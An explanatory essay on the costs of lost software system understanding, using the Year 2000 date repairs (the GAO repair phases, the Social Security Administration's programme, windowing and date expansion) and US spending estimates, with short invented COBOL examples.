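# Year 2000 repairs and the COBOL failures of 2020 as costs of lost system understanding

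## What it means to lose understanding of a software system

System understanding is the knowledge of what a piece of software does, why it does it, and what a given change would break. An organisation can lose that knowledge while the software keeps running, and it usually discovers the loss when something outside forces a change. Two episodes have become the standard examples. In the late 1990s, companies and governments searched their programs for years stored as two digits. In 2020, several US states struggled to pay unemployment benefits from decades-old systems, and New Jersey publicly called for COBOL programmers. The usual accounts understate how hard it is to tell how much of the cost in either episode came from lost understanding and how much from more ordinary causes.

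### COBOL, mainframes and legacy systems

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business records. A committee of computer manufacturers and US government agencies designed it in 1959, when moving programs to a new machine was expensive. A survey that year put the average installation's programming cost at $800,000 and the cost of translating its programs for new hardware at $600,000. COBOL statements read like stiff English. Banks and government agencies still run COBOL programs, mostly on mainframes, large central computers that handle high volumes of transactions. Most COBOL work today is maintaining existing programs. These programs are the usual example of a legacy system, an old system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change.

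Here is an invented fragment from a benefits office, without the surrounding declarations:

```cobol
FD  CLAIM-FILE.
01  CLAIM-RECORD.
    05  CLAIMANT-ID      PIC 9(9).
    05  BIRTH-YEAR       PIC 99.
    05  WEEKLY-BENEFIT   PIC 9(3)V99.

    READ CLAIM-FILE
        AT END      MOVE "Y" TO NO-MORE-CLAIMS
        NOT AT END  PERFORM CHECK-CLAIM
    END-READ.

CHECK-CLAIM.
    IF BIRTH-YEAR < 35
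        PERFORM PENSION-OFFSET
    END-IF.
```

The upper part of the code defines one record in a file of claims, with nine digits for the claimant's number, two for the year of birth and five for the weekly payment (the V marks the decimal point and takes up no space). READ fetches the next record. If there is one, the program runs CHECK-CLAIM, which sends anyone born before 1935 through another routine, PENSION-OFFSET. It would also send a claimant born in 2003 through that routine, because the year is stored as 03. The Year 2000 repairs had to remove faults of this kind.

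Anyone who reads COBOL can work out from these lines what the program does, but not why. The 35 may come from a statute, a court settlement, or a stopgap that somebody meant to remove. It is a business rule, a rule of the organisation that the code carries out, and the code may be the only place where it survives. The reason for the rule is missing from the source text unless a programmer explained it in a comment and later programmers kept that comment up to date.

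Suppose a programmer widens BIRTH-YEAR to four digits, in the program and in the file, and changes the 35 to 1935. The fragment now works and no longer treats the claimant born in 2003 as a pensioner. But the payment has moved two places to the right in the file, and another program, say the one that prints cheques, still reads the file in the old layout. For a claimant born in 1961 with a benefit of $231.00, the file now holds 1961 followed by 23100. The cheque program takes 19 as the year and the next five digits, 61231, as the payment, and unless a check on record length stops it, it prints a cheque for $612.31. Nothing in the fragment refers to the cheque program. A patient reader can trace the dependencies inside one program from its source, but finding those between programs means looking through other programs, job schedules and the routines of clerks.

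*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a system's goals, its code, and the team's shared understanding of it. Storey points out that nobody needs to understand the whole of a large system, as long as the team understands enough of it between them. People record the reasons for a decision best at the time they make it, and recovering those reasons later can be difficult or impossible.

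### Naur's argument and the case against it

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that written records could never be enough to preserve understanding of a program. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documents are by-products. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can tell which part of the world each part of the code deals with, defend why the code is as it is, and see how to fit in a new demand.

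The argument depends on that last ability. To fit a change in well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that people recognise such resemblances much as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria that anyone could state, so nobody could write the criteria down in a manual.

Naur's best evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that ignored facilities described at length in the documents and would have wrecked the design. The first group spotted these problems at once and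 offered simple alternatives.

Naur's story is a recollection, with no names or measurements, and it supports less than he concluded from it. The rejected additions might well have run correctly, since Naur grants that a change can usually be made in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. The documents did not convey the judgement that keeps a design simple. That loss is real and makes later changes more expensive, but it does not show that documents cannot contain enough to keep a program working.

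Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called reviving it from documents alone "strictly impossible" and advised a new team to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost. Naur offered no figures to support this advice, and it is hard to follow when the code is the only record of a system's business rules.

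Many who accept the rest of Naur's argument doubt that it is impossible to convey a program's theory in writing. Jimmy Miller quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who agreed that programming is theory building but called this part an "unproved assertion" and trusted in better documentation. In Knuth's own method, literate programming, the programmer writes an explanation for human readers and embeds the code in it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) revives the method for AI coding tools because it holds that well-written prose conveys a program's theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's position. It argues that an AI coding agent begins each session with no memory of the last, so a program's theory has to be stored outside the agent, chiefly in the code. This argument shows where the theory would need to be for such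 agents to have it, but not that it is there.

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this point on machines. In the experiment, an AI agent rebuilt 29 software libraries from a statement of intent, with or without requirements and architecture documents that the researchers had recovered from the original code. The documents did not significantly change how many held-out tests the rebuilt libraries passed, but the paper concludes that they convey aspects of design that tests miss. Libraries are also an easier case than a benefits system, where much of the reasoning behind the code lies in law and office practice.

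People take over abandoned programs all the time. CodeUtopia's *in defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) defends Naur by arguing that the newcomers build their own mental model, which is not the original theory. But an organisation that needs an urgent change can work with any serviceable theory. Naur's milder claim is enough for questions of cost, and it is hard to dispute. Rebuilding a theory from the program text is slow and frustrating, and the new theory may differ from the old in places that nobody notices until a change goes wrong.

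### How understanding goes missing

Understanding of a system is most often lost when people retire or move to newer work. *Measuring Program Comprehension*, a 2018 field study of two Chinese outsourcing firms by Xia, Bao and colleagues, cites staff turnover of 20 to 35% in IT companies. One interviewee described a maintenance team that kept losing people to new projects and left few comments, so every new function or bug fix began with reading the code from scratch. Naur thought a newcomer could take over the theory of a program only by working closely with people who already had it, as one learns an instrument. On that view, a retirement does the most damage when nobody has worked alongside the person retiring.

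Patches erode understanding of a system even when the staff doesn't leave. The compiler Naur describes passed to other programmers in the same organisation, who worked without guidance from its original developers. About ten years later, one of those developers learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

Sometimes an organization loses the source code itself. The program keeps working because the computer runs the machine code that a compiler produced from that source. A subtler problem arises when a programmer makes an emergency fix and never files the new source, because later readers then study a slightly different program from the one in use.

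When a company outsources its software, the theory of a program is held by another firm's staff, while the client keeps the documents. Naur describes a similar case, an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The maker's installers, who had worked on the system since the design stage, diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance but still regularly got stuck, and the installers easily resolved their difficulties when consulted.

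For some code, no one ever formed a theory in the first place. As Storey observes, people who write a program by hand, even badly, come away with at least a partial picture of it, but people who accept one from an AI model may not. Concern about this has produced the term comprehension debt, which Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, defines as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and modify it. Ahmad credits the term to the software developer Jason Gorman. The older term, technical debt, refers to the extra work that shortcuts in the code will cause later, and people can find those shortcuts by inspecting the code. Comprehension debt is a lack of understanding among the team, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is tidy and passes every test.

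Some authors call the same thing cognitive debt, but the term has several meanings. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found it used for a team's declining understanding of a system, a decline in individuals' mental engagement, and the risk to an organisation of being responsible for software it does not fully understand. Ahmad's definition is useful for old systems too, because it compares what people know about a system with what they need to know, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

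### How much of the work is comprehension

Understanding a software system takes a lot of time even when nobody has lost that understanding. Xia and colleagues put logging software on developers' machines and analysed 3,148 hours of work by 78 professionals on seven projects over two weeks. On average, the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% navigating through code and web pages, and 5% editing. Senior developers spent a smaller share on comprehension than juniors, and projects in maintenance required more comprehension than projects still in development.

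The 58% figure is inferred, because logging software cannot observe thought. The software counted time spent inspecting output or moving the mouse over text, plus every pause between one second and five minutes. The method came from *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, a 2015 paper by Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, which reported about 70% from some 200 hours of recordings of 18 developers. More than half of the recorded sessions came from one developer. Pauses accounted for about 66 of the 70 percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that a pause may be someone checking a phone.

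Other estimates are lower. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% over 34 changes, with wide variation between them, and notes that hard data are scarce. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment with ten participants that found about 35%. Around half seems a safe estimate, but the data are too limited to support a more precise figure.

None of this was measured on COBOL. The projects Xia and colleagues logged used Java and C#, and the oldest began in 2010. Their closest evidence comes from interviews, in which two developers who had led the re-engineering of legacy systems said that comprehension took more than 90% of the time on that work. The figure is an estimate from memory, but the developers plausibly attributed it to having little or no documentation, which meant they first had to write some from the code.

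The researchers also replayed 200 long periods in which people were trying to understand code, to see what had slowed them down. Missing or inadequate comments played a part in 46% of these periods and poor documentation in 40%. The researchers attributed none to unfamiliar business logic, although half of the ten interviewees named it as a difficulty. I would not read much into that zero, because screen logs show which file a person was looking at but not which business rule they were trying to understand.

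All these shares predate AI assistants, as *Evolving with AI* (2026) notes of the earlier research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) offers limited evidence of what has changed, from screen recordings of 74 tasks. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Reviewing code also requires understanding it, so the total share of time spent on comprehension may not have fallen much.

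Lost understanding adds only the effort beyond what a team that knew the system would have spent, since programmers reread their own programs too. None of these studies measured that extra effort, so none of these percentages should be taken as a measure of it.

### Three costs, and their look-alikes

Recovery cost is the time and money an organisation spends regaining enough understanding of a system to change it safely. In the invented benefits office, it is the weeks that programmers spend finding every program that reads CLAIM-FILE. Delay is the harm that builds up while an urgent change waits, as when the legislature raises benefits in March but claimants don't see the money until May. Damage from a wrong change is the harm done by many incorrect cheques like the one for $612.31. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier research linking incomplete understanding to faulty modifications.

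An organisation that no longer understands its system can choose, to some extent, between delay and the risk of damage. A team that changes the system without first recovering that understanding saves weeks but risks damage, while a careful team accepts the delay even under a deadline. The organisation pays for recovery from its technology budget, but claimants bear most of the delay, which no ledger records. Comparing budgets alone therefore misses part of the harm.

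The harder problem is attributing slow changes, crashes and wrong payments to lost understanding, because they can also have other causes. Old equipment can be slow or short of capacity even when the people who maintain it know it thoroughly. An underfunded office may have two excellent programmers but enough work for ten. A surge of claims can crash a new system that its builders understand well. A neglected public system can have all three problems at once, along with lost understanding, and each can make the others worse.

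Teams can also lose understanding of new systems. Storey describes a student team that stopped making progress in the eighth week of a course, when simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Storey's warning signs of lost understanding include reluctance to touch the system, newcomers who cannot get up to speed, and dependence on one or two people. Understaffing could produce all three. A more telling sign is surprise, when someone makes a change expecting one result and gets another. But surprise is evidence that lost understanding caused a system's problems only if a team that knew the system well, with the same machines, budget and caseload, would have avoided them.

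## How the Year 2000 repairs were done

### The fault and where it came from

A person born in 1935 turned 65 in 2000, but a program that stored years as two digits would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. If the programmer had declared the COBOL field for the answer without a sign, the field kept only the digits. The person's age then became 35, which was harder to notice as an error than a negative age. Other lengths of time went wrong in the same way. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the example of the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005, which a faulty program could calculate as 93.

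Comparisons and sorting failed too. A credit card that expired in 00 appeared to have expired almost a century earlier, and a file sorted by year put the records of 2000 before those of 1950. Some of these faults stopped a program or produced obviously wrong output. The committee also described programs that go on producing bad data undetected until much later, when staff have to correct the accumulated errors while they look for the source.

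Programmers left the century out of dates because storage was expensive. Memory for the IBM 7094, a computer of the early 1960s, cost about $1 per byte, enough to store one character. Data was entered on punched cards with 80 columns, each holding one character. On a record with four dates, two-digit years saved eight columns, a tenth of the card. According to the committee, programmers and managers knew they were building in a defect, but none of them expected software from the 1960s and 1970s to still be running in 2000.

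The old code was still running because organisations kept modifying their programs instead of replacing them. Any new program also had to exchange data with the old ones. It could have handled four-digit years internally and converted them to two digits for the exchange, but that added complexity and cost, so two-digit years remained in use long after the price of memory had fallen to about $1 per million bytes. By the 1990s, organisations still knew why the years had two digits, but they didn't know all the places where their programs used them.

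### The five phases

The standard procedure for the repairs came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) divides the work of finding, repairing and testing the affected code and data into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that every federal agency used this sequence.

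The awareness phase was mostly management work. An agency worked out how the date problem could affect its operations, won the support of its executives and appointed a programme manager with an office and a budget. GAO warned that few federal software groups scored above the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model, which rates how orderly an organisation's software work is. Many agencies were therefore starting the largest software project in their history without basic practices for running one. The lack of these practices would have cost them money even if they had understood their programs perfectly.

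In the assessment phase, agency staff listed every system and recorded what work depended on it, who owned it, what languages it was written in, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether the agency still had adequate source code and documentation for it. They then ranked the systems. Mission-critical ones had to be repaired or replaced, important ones should be, and marginal ones could wait. Only half of the 24 main departments and agencies had finished this phase by the end of August 1997, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

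During renovation, the repair itself, programmers converted, replaced or retired systems and wrote small programs to translate data that arrived in the wrong format. GAO told agencies to document each change and announce it to everyone who used the system or received its data.

In the validation phase, testers checked single modules, then groups of related modules, then the whole system, before running a trial on operational data. They needed a separate test facility, because moving the clock forward on a working machine could corrupt real records. GAO expected this phase to take more than a year for critical systems.

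During implementation, agencies put repaired systems back into service, often alongside systems still awaiting repair. GAO suggested running old and new versions in parallel for a time. It estimated that formal testing uncovers 80 to 90% of software errors, so agencies needed some months of normal operation before January 2000 to find the rest.

GAO estimated a share of effort only for validation. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO testimony given in February, Willemssen (1997) expected validation to take up to half of a programme's budget and resources. GAO's guide raised this to over half by September, and by early 1999 testing was taking 50 to 70% of a project's time and resources. That left 30 to 50% for the other four phases, so finding and correcting the dates, though laborious, was the smaller part of the job.

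Only part of that testing counts as recovery cost. A team that knew its system thoroughly would still have tested it, because a wrong benefit payment matters however well the programmers understand the code. But a team that cannot predict which programs a change will affect has to test more of them. Poor understanding must therefore have added to the cost of testing, though nobody measured how much.

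### Why finding the dates was harder than fixing them

"It's an easy problem," Dean Mesterharm said of the date fault in October 1995. "The problem is you have to go through your code." Mesterharm was in charge of computer systems at the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, and was speaking in Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks*. Widening one field takes a few minutes. The trouble was that a date could be anywhere and under any name, as in this invented continuation of the benefits program:

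```cobol
    MOVE BIRTH-YEAR TO WS-T1.
*>  ... several hundred lines later ...
    SUBTRACT WS-T1 FROM WS-T2 GIVING WS-T3.
    IF WS-T3 > 64
        PERFORM PENSION-OFFSET
    END-IF.
```

A search for the word YEAR finds the first line but misses the subtraction, where the fault is. A search for DATE also matches every UPDATE and CANDIDATE in the program. Some programmers had put years inside case numbers, and others had used 99 as a code for "no end date", which would become ambiguous in 1999.

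To find the subtraction, someone has to follow the birth year from field to field. In June 1995 SSA bought VIA/ALLIANCE, which helped with this. The agency's software library also had a scanner that pointed to code likely to contain dates. Mesterharm (1996), in *Statement by Dean Mesterharm*, told Congress that the two tools would speed up the analysis but staff would still have to look at every line. Programmers can now also use AI models for this kind of analysis.

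Programs also passed dates to each other in shared files such as CLAIM-FILE. SSA's systems were so interconnected that the agency tracked its repairs by module (a unit of code that performs one business function) rather than by system.

GAO told agencies to list as "non-repairable" any item for which they lacked source code or documentation. Agencies then had to replace the item, retire it or convert the data going in and out. Most suppliers of commercial products did not disclose their source code, so agencies tested these products from the outside and checked the warranties. SSA built a database where suppliers listed the products that met the government's requirements, and it opened the database to others in December 1997, according to Route Fifty's *SSA posts date code help* (1997).

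No search could cover other organisations' data. Every employer with 250 or more staff sent SSA its earnings reports on magnetic media, and Mesterharm did not expect them all to change formats at once. The usual solution was bridging, which GAO's *Social Security Administration* (1997) describes as receiving a file in one format, working out the century, and writing the file out again with four-digit years. SSA had to check more than 6,700 files it exchanged with outside organisations and about 4,200 more within its own operations and data centre. The Senate committee found that responsibility for the connections between federal, state and local systems was often unclear.

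Much of this labour was due to scale. No team can remember 30 million lines of code, and programmers who understood their own systems perfectly would still have had to write to thousands of employers. Recovery cost includes only the extra searching caused by bad names, missing documents and lost source code. An up-to-date data dictionary, a central record of what each field means and where programs use it, would have shortened the search considerably. GAO repeatedly described federal systems as poorly documented, so the extra searching was probably substantial, but agencies did not account for it separately.

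### Date expansion, windowing and encapsulation

Once programmers had found a date, they had several ways to repair it. The Senate committee's report lists ten approaches, including a return to paper. Most repairs to existing programs used a version of date expansion, windowing or encapsulation.

Date expansion changes the stored years from two digits to four, which removes the ambiguity until the year 10000. It also lengthens every record, so every program that reads the file has to change at the same moment or work through a bridge. Missing one such program can produce the cheque for $612.31. Some organisations kept two copies of a database, one in each format, until the last program had changed. Another variant stored the year as a binary number. Two bytes can represent more than 65,000 values, so a full year fits in the space of two characters and the record stays the same length. But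 any program that still expects two decimal digits will misread the year.

Windowing leaves the data alone. The program keeps two-digit years and infers the century from a cut-off year. With a cut-off of 20, the rule is:

```cobol
    IF YY < 20
        COMPUTE FULL-YEAR = 2000 + YY
    ELSE
        COMPUTE FULL-YEAR = 1900 + YY
    END-IF.
```

In 2000, this rule turns 00 into 2000 and 35 into 1935, and the subtraction gives the correct age of 65. The file layouts stay the same, so a team can repair one program at a time. But two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, in this case 1920 to 2019. A birth year of 1915 is stored as 15, which the program reads as 2015, so in 2000 it calculates an 85-year-old's age as minus 15.

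The cut-off also sets a date on which the fault returns. The program stores a claim filed in January 2020 as 20 and reads it back as 1920. A later cut-off delays the fault but misreads more of the older dates. The Senate committee's example window reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, which would work until the end of 2049 but would immediately move the birth of our 65-year-old from 1935 to 2035. Programmers could also make the window slide forward each year. This prevents the sudden failure, but the window still covers only a century, which is too short for a file of birth dates that includes both infants and centenarians.

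Encapsulation shifts dates so that an unrepaired program never has to process years after 1999. Programmers subtract 28 from each year that enters the program and add 28 to each year that comes out, because weekdays and leap years repeat every 28 years between 1901 and 2099. The year 2000 becomes 1972, which also began on a Saturday, and a birth year of 1935 becomes 1907, so the program still calculates the person's age correctly as 72 minus 07, or 65. The method works without changes to the code only if the code contains no fixed years. In the invented benefits program, someone would have to know about the rule that singles out people born before 1935 and change its cutoff to 07.

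| Repair | What programmers change | Age in 2000 of a person born in 1935 | Years it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | The stored data and every program that reads them | 2000 − 1935 = 65 | Up to 9999 |
| Windowing, cut-off 20 | The date logic in each program | 2000 − 1935 = 65 | 1920 to 2019 |
| Encapsulation, 28-year shift | The dates going in and out | 72 − 07 = 65 | 1928 to 2027 |

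SSA combined two of these methods. It expanded the years in its main databases, which held birth dates and earnings histories, and used windowing on its clerks' screens. Mesterharm explained that the screens were already full, so four-digit years would have meant redesigning them. The agency planned to redesign only the screens where a program could not work out the century.

People who chose a cut-off of 20 were relying on somebody to replace the program within two decades, much as the programmers of the 1960s had. The public record of what happened in January 2020 is patchy. In late 2019 Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs, warned customers that unpatched copies would misread two-digit years from 1 January 2020, because the pattern for recognising them stopped at 19. New York City's parking meters stopped accepting cards on the same day, which some press reports treated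 as a late Year 2000 failure.

Neither case is a clear example of a 1990s repair running out. Splunk was founded in 2003, so its programmers had made the old assumption again. The city attributed the meter failure to an end date in the payment software that the supplier had not extended. Confirmed cases of expired windows are hard to find, partly because a company that corrects a few bills dated 1920 has little reason to publish the cause. A forgotten window is still a risk, because the deadline may appear only in a line of code like `IF YY < 20`.

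### The Social Security Administration's ten years

SSA was the federal government's model case, so its programme is unusually well documented, but it was also better than the typical one. Kathleen Adams, who led the work, recalled in Government Executive's *Social Security's Success Story* (1998) that the programme began after someone tried to enter a repayment schedule running past 2000 at the end of 1989, and the system that tracked overpayments could not process it. (Mesterharm dated the first problem to 1988.) Staff then repaired a few representative programs to learn how long the rest would take. Adams did not remember having to persuade anyone at the agency that the work mattered.

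Six years later, most of the repair work was still to be done. By October 1995 SSA had converted its databases but, as Mesterharm admitted, had not changed the code. It had put a filter between the code and the data instead. The agency was evaluating 30 million lines, and Mesterharm estimated that making and testing the changes would take 300 employee-years. That is 100,000 lines per employee-year, or 400 lines a day with 250 working days in a year.

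Nobody can study unfamiliar benefits code at that pace. A programmer can decide whether a line handles a date and correct it if necessary, but will not learn why the rule on that line exists. The estimate makes sense only if most lines needed no more than a glance. SSA was paying only to relearn where its code handled dates and how it used them, and could leave the rest of its understanding of the system as it was.

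Mesterharm also quoted a price of 30 to 40 cents a line, or $9 million to $12 million for 30 million lines. Nextgov's *SSA ready for Year 2000* (1999) gave the cost of the finished programme as $48 million over ten years for 35 million lines, or about $1.37 a line. The comparison is rough, and the difference does not necessarily mean that the code proved harder to understand than expected, because Mesterharm had warned in 1996 that the agency-wide effort could take many more workyears than the 300.

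By the autumn of 1997 the Social Security Administration (SSA) had repaired almost 80% of the 24,000 modules in its central systems and had rerun tests to check that existing functions still worked. Officials believed that these systems held about 95% of the agency's critical software. They had left out the 54 state offices that decide whether applicants are medically eligible for disability benefits. The two contractors that had supplied the software for 42 of these offices reported at least 33 million more lines of code to check, compared with 34 million in the central systems.

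Those 33 million lines contained much repetition, because the 42 offices had started from the same two suppliers' products. But each state had modified its copy over the years, so the contractors had to assess, in effect, 42 different systems. One of the other 12 offices had about 600,000 lines of its own in more than 400 programs. SSA could not know how much work remained until somebody counted this code. The agency had misjudged how much of its critical software lay outside the central code, though its programmers may have understood that central code very well. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999) reports that the state systems were ready by the end of January 1999.

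SSA also found unexpected errors in code it had already repaired. In November 1998 the agency began trying out a tool that searched repaired programs for date errors. Willemssen (1999) reported to Congress in *Social Security Administration* that by 23 July 1999 the agency had checked 283 of its 308 critical applications, about 40 million lines, and found 1,565 errors in date fields, or about one in every 25,000 lines. By mid-July it had corrected only 44 of the applications and put them back in service.

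GAO described the tool as a search for errors introduced when programmers modified software after its repair. But such a search finds errors of any age, so the 1,565 errors may include dates that the original repair missed. SSA had been working on dates for ten years and was better prepared than almost any other agency, yet its staff still either overlooked some dates or put new errors into programs they had certified as safe.

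The Social Security Administration (SSA) had aimed to finish its repairs a year early. Its testers recorded the results of each application with current dates, ran it again with the clock and data moved past 2000, and compared the two. Specialists in the relevant benefits reviewed the output. From October 1998, SSA issued its monthly payments with repaired software. It also banned optional changes to its programs from September 1999 to the end of March 2000, and any program that had to change because of a new law went through certification again. By December 1999, staff had corrected all the errors a software tool had found.

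GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) describes three date faults that SSA found over the New Year weekend. Some e-mails carried the year 1900, others showed the wrong century in the subject line, and a report for claims examiners dropped a zero from 2000. None affected payments, and staff had corrected all three by 21 January. The leap day in February had also been a concern, because 1900 was not a leap year, but it passed without trouble.

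SSA's success owed a lot to people who already knew the code. Mesterharm had planned to do the whole job with the agency's own staff, at the expense of other projects. Having those programmers also helped SSA respond to an urgent change in the law in 2000, when Congress repealed the limit on what pensioners aged 65 to 69 could earn without losing benefits. The agency had promised automatic refunds, and *At SSA, a crack coding crew cranks out changes* (Daukantas, 2000) describes how it scrambled to put together an in-house team of COBOL and assembly language programmers to find the people affected, calculate what they were owed and pay them.

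### What became of the inventories

The repairs left organisations with records that many had never had. A completed inventory showed which systems an agency ran, who owned them, which parts of its work depended on them and where the source code was. SSA also had a database of its file exchanges and a set of test results to compare later changes against. Adams thought the lesson was that a systems portfolio is an asset, like a road that needs repaving from time to time. Federal agencies' cost estimates had reached $8.7 billion by June 1999, when GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) counted these inventories among the benefits of the effort and urged agencies to continue the practice in later projects.

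It is much less clear whether organisations kept their inventories up to date. By April 2000 SSA had added its Year 2000 contingency plans to its permanent emergency plans and was testing the date-checking tool on ordinary software projects, but it did not yet have a plan to review which of its other practices were worth keeping. GAO recommended that it make one and later marked the recommendation as implemented. That shows that SSA acted on the advice, but not that anyone was still updating the inventory five years later. For most other organisations there is even less evidence. An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone makes a change without recording it, and after January 2000 there was no longer a deadline to make people record changes. Even an up-to-date inventory would not have included the reasons behind the business rules in the code.

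## What the Year 2000 repairs cost, and whether they were worth it

### The American total

The usual figure for US spending on the Year 2000 problem, $100 billion, comes from the Commerce Department. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) estimated that the country would spend about that much from 1995 to 2001, or $365 per resident. They were confident only that the total would be at least $50 billion, and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. A closer estimate was impossible because companies often could not separate Year 2000 work from ordinary maintenance and upgrades.

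Brown and Campbell used two estimates of the cost. Analysts at the Federal Reserve estimated $65 billion for 1998 to 2000: $50 billion from the private sector, $10 billion from the federal government and $5 billion from states and localities. They took the private figure from companies' filings with the stock market regulator and thought it was probably low. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses in early 1999 and estimated $114 billion for the full seven years. This covers staff, contractors, hardware and software, but excludes legal fees and the chips embedded in equipment other than computers.

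The two estimates are closer than they look. IDC's amounts for 1998, 1999 and 2000 add up to $66 billion, compared with the Federal Reserve's $65 billion. This agreement is reassuring because one estimate used company filings and the other used surveys. But both depended on what companies chose to call a Year 2000 cost, so they could share an error.

Some newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times in *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*, printed $114 billion because they used IDC's number instead of the Commerce Department's rounded one. The Times article also gives peaks of $32 billion in 1998 and $29 billion in 1999, which match IDC's figures for those years.

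None of these totals includes the cost of work that organisations put off. The agency that ran Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, delayed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 budget law because its programmers were busy with Year 2000 repairs. Congress gave the tax service more time to carry out 13 provisions of another law. GAO expected the backlog to be expensive but could not estimate the cost.

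### Worldwide totals and forecasts

Worldwide figures are much less reliable. On 1 January 2000 John Koskinen, who led the federal government's Year 2000 effort, told reporters that the world had spent $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*. The American half matches the Commerce Department's estimate, but it is unclear how he arrived at the rest. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists several higher estimates. The consultancy Gartner put American spending alone at $150 billion to $225 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist put the world total at $500 billion. Another IDC project estimated $320 billion worldwide, including $134 billion for the United States. That American figure is $20 billion higher than the one IDC had given the Commerce Department.

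The forecasts had been higher still. About two and a half years before 2000, consultants expected the world to spend between $300 billion and $1.2 trillion, not counting lawsuits. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating programming projects, reported that range and ran its own simulation of a company with 200 systems and 18.4 million lines of code, assuming that 6% of the code would have to be added or modified. Over 1,000 trials with varying assumptions, the cost averaged $1.09 per line of all the company's code and ranged from $0.36 to $3.19.

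About a dollar per line seems right for code that programmers went through. Brown and Campbell mention that the Union Pacific railway expected to need 200,000 hours for 12 million lines of COBOL. At QSM's labour rate of $14,583 a month, that comes to about $1.46 a line, close to SSA's $1.37.

It was hard to know how many lines there were. QSM applied its rule to the Defense Department's 112,000 programs, assuming 92,000 lines in each, and got a cost of about $10 billion. But in the simulation 92,000 lines was the average size of a system, and the department had only 9,300 systems. Using the number of systems instead gives less than $0.9 billion. The department's own estimate at the time was $1.1 billion, and by May 1999 it had risen to $3.66 billion. Anyone forecasting the worldwide cost had to guess how much software thousands of organisations had, and QSM noted that many of them had no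 organised record of it.

### Why the federal estimate nearly quadrupled

The federal government's estimate of its Year 2000 repair costs rose every quarter for more than two years. In February 1997 the 24 main departments and agencies expected to spend $2.3 billion. The estimate rose to $4.7 billion a year later, $7.5 billion by February 1999 and $8.7 billion in May 1999. Defense, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services accounted for over four-fifths of the increase. The Treasury's estimate went from $319 million to $1.9 billion, and that of Health and Human Services went from $91 million to $1.1 billion.

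Jacob Lew, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explained the increase at the U.S. Senate's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999). He attributed the first $2.4 billion, up to March 1998, to a "better understanding of the scope of the problem" and to agencies paying more attention to their estimates. Officials had at first expected to repair mainly mainframes and old applications, but then learned that desktop computers, embedded chips and telecommunications equipment were affected too.

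Part of the rise came from discovery, mostly of whole classes of equipment that the early estimates had left out, rather than from relearning what old code does. A good inventory would have prevented some of these omissions, so they partly reflect agencies' poor knowledge of what they owned. Some of the rise was also bookkeeping. When OMB decided that a cost such as replacing chips should count, agencies added it to their estimates, including those for earlier years.

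Lew gave more specific causes for the later increases. The estimate for fiscal year 1999 rose by $2.8 billion, mostly for repairs, testing, replacement chips and plans for keeping services going if systems failed. The estimate for fiscal year 2000 rose by $509 million, mainly for project offices and for retesting. Together with a small revision to earlier years, the increases Lew described add up to about $5.9 billion. (OMB left out some costs that agencies had reported, so its totals were lower than GAO's.)

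By Lew's account, discovery and better estimating explain about 40% of the rise, and lost understanding of the code may have caused only a small part of that 40%. It may also have caused some of the later increase. Twenty-five organisations told Congress and OMB that work already under way was costing more than planned, which is what an agency would have reported if its programs had proved harder to follow than expected.

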